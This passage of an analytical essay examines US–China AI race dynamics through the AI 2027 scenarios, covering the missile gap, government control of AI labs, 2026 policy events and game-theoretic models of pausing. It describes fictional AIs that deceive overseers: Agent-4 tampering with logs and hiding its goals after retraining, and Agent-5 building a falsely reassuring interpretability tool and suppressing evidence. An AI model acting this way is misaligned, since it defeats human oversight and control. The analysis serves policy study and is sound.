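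Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. The new method was better, but its estimates were still far too high.

Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona mission returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated September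 21, 1961 and since declassified. The Air Force still estimated about 50. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and had probably been ahead since 1959.

The fear had some basis. According to the same estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Its forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 was accurate, as the actual number was 91. The Soviets did go on to build a large ICBM force. A later estimate published by the State Department put the total at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and by 1972 it was above 1,500.

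### What carries over to AI

The Manhattan Project hired private companies, but it was a single state project and the government owned what they made. American AI comes from several competing companies, and The Wire China describes the race to AGI as a race between them. Domestic competition can push a developer to hurry even if the foreign threat turns out to be imaginary, as the threat of a German bomb did.

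Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is also a commercial product. CNAS (2026) expects commercial incentives to strongly influence how AI develops and spreads. To attract customers, companies have to show what their models can do, and several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. The Allies feared the worst in 1942 partly because they could see almost nothing of Germany's bomb program, whereas outsiders can see much more of Chinese AI. But companies keep some models for internal use, and the race argument is mostly about those.

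The call to action also depends on the winner gaining a sudden and enormous advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that, for the analogy to hold, superintelligence would have to shift the balance of power as abruptly as nuclear weapons did. Even the bomb is a doubtful example of a decisive strategic advantage, since the American nuclear monopoly did not allow Washington to dictate to Moscow.

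The comparison fails most seriously on control. In 1942 the bomb's designers worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they had a theory that let Hans Bethe calculate that it almost certainly would not. The committee in *AI 2027* has no comparable calculation for Agent-4. A bomb also has no goals of its own, so the country that built it first could be sure of controlling it, but the first country to build a misaligned superintelligence may not be able to control it.

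Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) similarly finds no established measures of national AI compute comparable to those for nuclear stockpiles. But Soviet missiles were also hard to count before the US had Corona spy satellites. Chips can now be partly counted, and Epoch AI has estimated each country's share of the world's AI compute. Algorithms are much harder to observe. Satellite photographs of every building in DeepCent's sealed zone would not have shown that the chips inside were running a stolen copy of Agent-2.

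### A fair test of the missile gap

The missile gap is a poor argument for the view that China's AI abilities are illusory. Anyone today can test China's open-weight models, which are only months behind the best American ones, whereas Americans in 1960 had no way to test Soviet missiles. The Soviet ability to build an ICBM was also real, but American analysts wrongly inferred hundreds of missiles from a few successful tests. People make a similar leap when they infer from good Chinese models that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, and the public evidence for that is weak.

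The perceived gap also runs in the opposite direction. Americans in the late 1950s thought they were behind when they were ahead. Most estimates of AI in 2026 put America ahead, and the fear is that its lead is too short. *AI 2027* uses the phrase "AI gap" for China's lag in August 2027, but in the story the lag is real and both governments know that China is behind. To use the missile gap against the committee's reasoning, a critic would have to show that DeepCent was much more than two months behind.

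That would be difficult, because China has unreleased models too, as Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Someone who denies that there is a secret Chinese superintelligence project is in much the same position as the CIA in 1960. A lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that such a project exists if it would be hard to hide, as with Inlow's missing construction workers. A project that needed a large share of China's scarce chips would probably leave traces, but an algorithmic breakthrough at an existing company might not.

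The consequences of a mistake have also changed. After Sputnik, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Some of that money was surely wasted, but the United States kept control of the weapons it bought. If the committee overestimates DeepCent, it may leave a hostile AI in charge of OpenBrain's research. Underestimating DeepCent could be just as dangerous if a short lead is decisive, so the missile gap is no reason to assume the less alarming estimate is right. Its best lesson for the committee is to ask what a large Chinese effort would look like, then check whether anyone has seen it.

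The committee may not have time to check, because OpenBrain's lead is two months. American intelligence took four years, from August 1957 to September 1961, to correct its estimate of the Soviet missile force. The country could wait that long because its bombers could already reach the Soviet Union.

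## Government control of AI projects

OpenBrain is a private company, unlike the Manhattan Project, but government officials sit on the committee that decides what to do about Agent-4. People use "nationalization" for anything from this kind of shared oversight to outright ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a spectrum, with a single project run directly by the state at the extreme end.

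### Four degrees of control

In the mildest form of government control, a government that buys a company's AI can require background checks or better security as a condition of the contract, and a company that objects can give up the contract. On a joint committee, officials also help make decisions about the research itself. If the government pools compute, it takes chips, or at least the use of them, from some companies and gives them to another. In a single state project, it brings the researchers and chips together and decides what they build.

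| Degree of control | What the government decides | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Security conditions in contracts** | Who may work on the AI and how the company protects it | OpenBrain from February 2027 |
| **Joint oversight committee** | Whether to keep using a model, together with company leaders | OpenBrain from October 2027, in both endings |
| **Forced pooling of compute** | Which company gets the chips | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Elaris Labs in the later scenario |
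| **Single state project** | What to build, and who builds it | DeepCent in *AI 2027*, and Aschenbrenner's "Project" |

In *AI 2027*, the US government increases its control over OpenBrain reluctantly. When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February 2027, a staffer writes the President a memo with options up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the President settles for stricter contract terms. In October, after the leak about Agent-4, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. The government gets its seats on the committee by expanding the same defense contract.

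In the story, China's government takes more control of AI projects than the US government does, and starts earlier. It first requires companies to share information, and within about a year they merge into DeepCent's collective. The sealed Centralized Development Zone contains a data center and secure housing and offices for the researchers. Centralization is China's only advantage, and it doesn't make up for the country's shortage of compute.

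Aschenbrenner's essays call the American effort "the Project". He expected the government to take charge of it without formally buying the companies, perhaps through a joint venture under defense contracts. The national security agencies would effectively run the work, so this arrangement belongs near the top of the scale.

The merger in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is harder to classify because it happens in two steps. The three leading American companies in this scenario are OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. In October 2027, NeuroMorph joins Elaris in an ordinary business deal that gives NeuroMorph's shareholders 40% of the combined company. The government then shuts down Agent-4, forces OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to Elaris, and sets up an oversight committee at Elaris. Elaris ends up with forcibly pooled compute and joint oversight, but it remains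 a company.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Both scenarios rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law from 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers other powers, including voluntary agreements with industry.

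The scenarios depend on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which contains several powers of very different strength. The first lets the government get the same product as everyone else, but sooner, which Rozenshtein (2026) calls queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Officials use this power routinely. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for its AGI program is an example. Title I also lets the President compel a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used allocation since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

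The government could use the allocation power to move compute from one company to another. In *AI 2027* the White House plans to use the DPA to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. The original act might have allowed this because it included a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president today could perhaps order a company to let OpenBrain use its data centers, though the company would still own them. The companies would sue, and Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of sweeping powers drawn from ambiguous laws. Neither scenario covers the lawsuit, though with a two-month lead, even a short court order blocking the transfer would matter.

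It is less clear that the DPA could stop an AI. Congress wrote it to increase industrial production. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that President Trump named the act in September 2026 as one of the existing laws that could rein in AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested such laws against the most advanced models. A president could use the act's allocation power to deny chips to a suspect project. In the later scenario, though, the order to terminate Agent-4 comes first, as a separate step, and the story gives no legal basis for it.

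The act might also not be in force when it is needed. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and after another short extension it was due to expire in December 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it until 2031 but limit the Title I priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A president who believed America was about to lose to China would probably declare an emergency, so this limit would do little to prevent the transfers in the scenarios.

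### How control changes the decision

Government backing first removes OpenBrain's American rivals from the debate over slowing down. In July 2027 the trailing companies, which are about six months behind, ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because it already has the President's support. When the committee meets in October, the only competitor anyone mentions is DeepCent. Executives can therefore oppose a pause by saying it would endanger the country's future, a patriotic argument that sounds responsible where a commercial one about market share would sound selfish.

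Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object. Apart from Chinese spies, only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do. In May the defense contract starts to require security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might talk to outsiders. The company hardly misses their labor because AI does most of the work by then, but it has lost some of the people most likely to ask hard questions about Agent-4. One spy still goes undetected until August, when the government catches them by wiretapping employees.

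Britain's AI Security Institute might have provided an outside check, since OpenBrain had agreed to share its models before deployment. But OpenBrain defines deployment as public release and shares nothing. Public oversight comes only after a whistleblower leaks the memo, despite the firings meant to prevent leaks.

The officials who join the decision have spent the summer thinking about war, and have asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers. A much smaller group studies what to do if an AI goes rogue, and the intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would ally itself with a foreign power. So the officials think about even the danger from their own AI in terms of an enemy. However, they also agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centers, which suggests that military habits can also help.

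The same government has powers that OpenBrain lacks. If OpenBrain paused on its own, it could neither make its American competitors pause nor obtain their chips. In the slowdown ending, the government gets OpenBrain most of those chips. The later scenario has the clearest example of the state stopping an AI that a company wanted to keep. The President decides that the country cannot run a model "more likely than not to be misaligned", although the test results are ambiguous and a shutdown could mean losing the race.

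Employees of real companies have asked for this kind of authority. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a July petition in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed pacing development with the White House. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. This would require a regulator with real power but not a merger.

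### One Western project or several

Supporters of a single project want to end the race between American companies. If OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris had been one organization, they would have had no reason to cut corners to stay ahead of one another. A single project would also have all the companies' compute, so it could devote more to safety and still outpace China. After the forced sale, Elaris devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control. NeuroMorph had raised its share only from 4% to 9% when it was worried about its own model a few months earlier.

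The other main argument for centralization is security. A thief can choose the worst-defended of several companies, and in *AI 2027* the trailing companies adopt only some of OpenBrain's new precautions. A single project would have only one perimeter to guard, with military help. But it would also keep every valuable secret in one place, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its military guards. Centralization would probably help more against ordinary thieves than against a leading state's top-priority operation.

 

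The strongest objection to a single project is that it would give a few people control of the most capable AI, with no comparable rival. Where there are several companies, they can expose one another's failures and hire one another's unhappy staff, and a government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another. Rendall and colleagues' warning about an American dictator applies most directly to a single project.

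Merging the companies would also leave the country with fewer independent models. In the later scenario, the President has Elaris's model, Elara-3, and Agent-4 test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own logs, so the results are unclear, but Elara-3 finds it increasingly likely that Agent-4 is hostile. Elara-3 then takes over the research. The government can shut down its best AI partly because another company has built a good one by different methods. OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* has no such substitute and has to fall back on a weaker system.

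A state project might alarm Beijing more than competing companies do, since it would look like a weapons program. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes after hawks in the party warn about the American lead. Pooling compute can also alarm Beijing, as it does in the scenario's slowdown ending. But Beijing might find it easier to make a deal with one project than with five companies that Washington does not fully control.

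Most of the benefits don't depend on a merger. The government could impose the same security rules on every company, and could order all of them to pause at once. Only pooling the companies' resources gives one developer a much larger lead over China, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain refuses to use that lead to pause. Merging is also harder to reverse than waiting, because a government can merge companies later if it has to, but would struggle to split up a state project whose leaders had come to depend on it.

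### Washington and the AI companies in 2026

The United States came closest to using compulsory powers on an AI developer in a dispute over who sets the rules for military use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on February 24 Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop the restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require other Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's model, Claude, in their work.

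Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national defense and the other as a danger to it. The legal strength of the DPA threat depended on what the Pentagon wanted. It could argue that Claude without the contract restrictions was the same product on different terms. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been much harder to defend, since that looks like a demand for a new product, and companies can normally reject priority orders for things they do not supply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators warned that using the DPA against an American company would weaken the country in its competition with China.

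Anthropic refused. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the DPA threat that Friday and instead designated the company a supply chain risk, giving the military six months to switch to other suppliers. *Trump vs Anthropic* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Trump told all federal agencies the same night to stop using the company's tools. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

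The government exerted control through contracts, with exclusion as the penalty. Officials tried to remove restrictions that the developer wanted to keep, whereas in *AI 2027* they restrict an AI that may be dangerous. The administration gave up Claude even though it was then the only model in the military's classified systems and a defense official had told Axios, "we need them and we need them now". This counts against the assumption that a government will never give up its best AI. The administration could do so because xAI had just signed a contract for classified work and OpenAI and Google were negotiating. The President has the same advantage in the later scenario.

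The government's response to safety failures was much gentler. In June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and the next day OpenAI published a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, so it could evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI was improving itself. With those measurements, officials would at least know when a company was approaching OpenBrain's position.

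On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean Washington has started a superintelligence project. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It promises four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start".

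The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

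The accord therefore gives the government less control than even the mildest arrangement in the scenarios, since a contract can at least be enforced. Unlike OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, the board committees include no government officials. The task force is a little closer to the story. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, attended Hegseth's February meeting with Amodei as a Pentagon official. National security officials are already the ones asking the companies about safety, but they have no vote on what the companies do with a model.

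Nothing in the public record up to early December 2026 resembles forced pooling of compute or a single state project. If researchers at one of these companies had found in that month what OpenBrain's researchers find in Agent-4, the company's leaders would have decided whether to keep using the model. The President could have tried to overrule them, but only with powers that no court had tested for that purpose, the best known of which was about to expire.

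## How rivalry defeats a warning

In *AI 2027*, a committee with ten votes decides what happens to Agent-4. It hears the same evidence in both endings, but votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Humanity survives if two members switch their votes, so even in this story, competition with China does not determine the outcome by itself.

### The memo and the vote

The noise tests and probe readings in the researchers' memo might each have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the AI is misaligned. OpenBrain also has lie detectors for its AIs, but they raise so many false alarms that the company ignores them.

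The safety team wants to bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. This would be disruptive, because Agent-4 now runs much of OpenBrain's daily work.

When the memo leaks, the public also learns that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs and has alarming bioweapons abilities. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies answer that there is an arms race and that America has to be first, but neither point is a reason to think Agent-4 is safe.

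The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it further carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents point to the inconclusive evidence and the short lead over China, rather than trying to prove that Agent-4 is loyal. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

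In the race ending, OpenBrain edits the document that sets out Agent-4's principles and retrains the model with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. Its goals are unchanged, and the company is now less likely to discover them. The safety team writes more memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

In the slowdown ending, the committee gives way to public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to one another in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers and uses weaker AIs to find lies in the copies' messages, then trains a better lie detector on those lies. Contradictions between isolated copies finally convince the company's leaders, who by then have "far more than enough evidence for most people", according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

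The decisive evidence therefore appears only after the vote to slow down. Restricting Agent-4 is probably the only way to get proof, so a committee that insisted on having proof first might never act. Rivalry makes this problem harder to escape, because every week spent looking for proof gives DeepCent another week to catch up.

### After the vote to continue

By November 2027, Agent-5 can identify what evidence would make the committee stop, and it prevents that evidence from appearing. It builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee grants Agent-5 more freedom because things seemed fine a month ago, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close.

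In November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's frightened leader offers large concessions in return for a pause. The lead was too short to allow a pause in October, but OpenBrain's leaders now treat it as a reason to continue. They ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the President agrees with them.

In December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Most of them talk to it for hours every day, and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. In 2028 the generals, alarmed by what Agent-5 has told them about Chinese weapons, drop their objection to taking humans out of the loop. The public gets access the same year, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case is correct, but it doesn't address whether Agent-5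 itself is loyal.

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The committee therefore had only about two months to reverse its October decision.

### A comparison of expected losses

Nobody tells the committee how likely a takeover is, or how much worse it would be than a Chinese victory. The right choice depends on both. One way to see how is to compare expected losses, counting each bad outcome in proportion to its probability:

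continuing = pT

pausing = q[p′T + (1 − p′)L] + (1 − q)p₀T

- T is the loss from an AI takeover, and L is the loss from a rival's victory.
- p is the risk that the leader's AI is misaligned and takes over if work continues, and p₀ is that risk after a pause.
- p′ is the same risk for the rival's AI.
- q is the chance that the rival wins if the leader pauses.

The first part of the risk of pausing covers the case where the rival wins and either loses control of its AI or uses it to dominate. The second part covers the case where the leader still wins, with an AI that is probably safer.

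Suppose a takeover counts as 100, each side's AI has a 30% risk of causing one, and a pause would cut the leader's risk to 5%. The table compares the two choices for three values of L. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Loss from a rival's victory | Continuing | Pausing, if the rival then has a 40% chance of winning | Pausing, if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 30 | 23 | 14 |
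| **50** | 30 | 29 | 17 |
| **80** | 30 | 37 | 21 |

If pausing carries a 40% chance of losing the race, the choice is nearly even for someone who rates the harm of Chinese dominance at 50. Pausing is clearly better at a rating of 30 and clearly worse at 80. Two committee members could agree on every fact about Agent-4 and still vote differently, because one of them thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction. But if the pause is short enough to leave the rival only a 20% chance of winning, pausing is better even by that member's rating.

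The probability of misalignment matters just as much. If it were 10% for both AIs, pausing would make sense only if L were below about 8. If it were 50% for both, pausing would be better even if L were 100. "Inconclusive" could describe the evidence in either case. In the story, both AIs are misaligned. Setting both risks to 100% gives a loss of 100 for continuing and 43 for pausing, however bad a Chinese victory would be.

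A high risk on the rival's side alone favors continuing. If the Chinese AI were certain to take over and Agent-4 had only a 30% chance of doing so, the expected loss would be 43 from pausing and 30 from continuing. Someone who considers Chinese developers reckless can therefore favor continuing even without fearing the Chinese government.

The comparison also assumes that the leader is sure to win if it continues, and it leaves out war, which Rendall and colleagues count among the three main dangers of a race. Both simplifications make continuing look better than it is. If the rival still had a 10% chance of winning, the break-even value of L would rise from about 54 to 71.

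On the other hand, a misaligned AI might fight back when people restrict it. In comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". If such resistance meant that a pause cut the risk only to 20%, the choice would break even at an L of about 21.

### Models in which both sides choose

The comparison above treats the rival's behavior as fixed. Game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

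*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Success is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. In the earlier notation, e is L divided by T.

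If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s minus the lead, which would also lower its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Letting the leader win is at least as good for the second team as long as s is no more than the lead divided by e, so the leader can choose that much safety without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4.

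Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum. Then two fully informed teams cause a disaster two-thirds of the time, and five do so five-sixths of the time. If the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk falls to one half.

The model doesn't include a warning, however. The teams choose their level of safety once, before seeing any test results, and cannot pause to reconsider.

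*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), presents a more recent model in which two firms can watch each other and stop for good. The model may also apply to countries. Each firm profits from being more advanced than the other, but advancing the technology risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. Past a certain point, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point. If they would find out too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Too little trust in the rival's rationality also leads to disaster.

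Better information makes the teams in Armstrong's model less safe because a leader who learns that its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. OpenBrain and DeepCent would be safer with better information about whether the other had stopped, since the leader would then have a reason to stop too. OpenBrain's committee has a figure for DeepCent's lag, but no reliable way to check whether DeepCent has stopped.

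A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds safety research that advances at a fixed speed. The danger grows as AI gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium; at intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria; and at high levels, only restraint is. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An AI that is already too far ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause. This is true of Agent-4, so the researchers want OpenBrain to stop using it, not just stop work on its successor.

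*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The expected-loss comparison gives the same result if pausing would certainly hand the rival victory and both sides' AIs are equally risky. The risk of takeover is then the same whether the leader pauses or races, so only losing to the rival affects the decision. A warning could change that decision only by showing that the leader's AI was more dangerous than the rival's.

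### When restraint is in a country's interest

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the race argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They conclude that racing would still be a mistake, because it could provoke an attack, lead to a loss of control over the AI, or let the few people in charge end democracy at home.

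They think America could avoid provoking an attack in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. America might keep its project secret, which would be difficult because the data centers would be so large. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

One of their own examples supports the committee members who vote to continue. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction (L = T in the earlier notation) will go ahead, because 20% is more than 10%. If China's project also had a 10% risk of losing control, America would do better to hold back if Chinese dominance were less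 than about 44% as bad as extinction.

Katzke and Futerman hope both countries will hold back. They argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table seems to swap the payoffs for a one-sided race, which by their definition should be 2 for the racer and 0 for the other side. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect monitoring could be enough.

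That low threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2. The President in *AI 2027* clearly values it much more, since he refuses a pause that China badly wants. He may be wrong, but a trust dilemma exists only if leaders see the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each kind of dilemma applies. Two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of disaster based loosely on expert surveys, and a moratorium with no risk. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster costs C. For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain what superintelligence would take, their formulas give these results:

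- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If disaster counts as 100, a state should pause alone only if losing the race counts as about 10 or less. The threshold is this low because a state that pauses while an equal rival races has only an 18% chance of winning.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the other side less willing. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice does best to pause, even though its rival will race. The committee is right to expect DeepCent to continue in such a case, but wrong to conclude that OpenBrain must too. The size of the lead also matters in the model in *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), where rivals competing for a large prize can avoid a race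 only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

In the moratorium model, a riskier race is automatically a faster one, so doubling the risk of racing to 30% raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 21. This makes sense for a developer that cuts corners to save time, but it doesn't fit the memo, which makes Agent-4 look more dangerous without making it any faster. Roussel and colleagues also point out that the states they model choose only once. The committee could pause for a month, investigate, and then decide again. Single-choice models leave out this option, which sacrifices the least.

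### Evidence from tabletop exercises

Role-playing exercises offer a different kind of evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

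Company teams generally raced, and they often promised governments safety while neglecting it internally. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Competitors usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, and deception was common even then. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

This is weak evidence about real governments. The findings summarize the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They decided during play whether an advanced AI turned out to be safe, so a tendency for races to end badly may partly reflect their existing beliefs. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where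 concern about AI is common. The game was mainly for teaching, and it puts players in a race from the start, so it cannot show how they would treat a warning if they were not racing.

Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that countries losing a race will attack, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Kokotajlo says that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in the AI Futures Project's exercises, which at least suggests that players don't always race to the end.

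### Would OpenBrain have been careful without a rival?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* raises a doubt about how much racing matters. Three American companies are close together in its scenario, but it gives little weight to the possibility that fiercer competition might make everything more dangerous, because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027* and has very little left to cut.

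The author still thinks that racing makes catastrophe more likely, and argues only that extra rivals add little when a company already neglects safety. But the argument can be taken further, because if OpenBrain would have spent 3% on safety without any serious rival, then the race did not make Agent-4 misaligned. The scenario gives this some support. In the summer of 2027, Elaris spends 7% and NeuroMorph raises its share to 9% under much the same pressure, so a race leaves companies some choice. But OpenBrain has been racing from the beginning, so nobody can say what it would have spent otherwise.

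The 3% also concerns how Agent-4 became misaligned, which happened before anyone wrote the memo. China matters much more in the committee's vote, which is a separate step. If no rival could overtake OpenBrain, the losses in the earlier example would be 5 from pausing and 30 from continuing. The evidence would be just as inconclusive, but the committee would have little reason not to investigate.

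Even so, fear of a rival doesn't always defeat a warning. When the White House shuts down Agent-4 in the later scenario, officials accept that neither country will win if the AI is misaligned. By then the public is also angry about AI, partly because a NeuroMorph model removed a safety check from hospital software and four patients died.

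## Settlements, verification and treaties brokered by AI

The committee in *AI 2027* hardly considers a treaty, because the less worried researchers call one extreme and unlikely. Yet both endings include a US–China treaty on AI, signed within about two years of the committee's vote. The race argument's fourth premise, that no enforceable agreement is available, therefore holds in October 2027, when people most need an agreement, but fails once AIs do the negotiating.

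### Who wants a deal, and when

China asks for a halt whenever it is behind or expects to be, and the United States never accepts. It asks in August 2027 and again in October, when European leaders, India, Israel and Russia make the same demand. It asks once more in November in the race ending, or in December in the slowdown ending, when the two sides are level but OpenBrain has far more compute.

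In December the diplomats have several options besides war. The two countries could pause AI development, merge their research into one international project, or create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs. Both have already worked on the technology to enforce a deal. They do nothing, because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that the technology would detect cheating.

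A simple calculation shows why the leader is so hard to persuade. Let control of the future count as 100. Suppose America has a probability p of winning the race, and the race carries a risk d of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Racing is then worth:

100 × p × (1 − d) to America

100 × (1 − p) × (1 − d) to China

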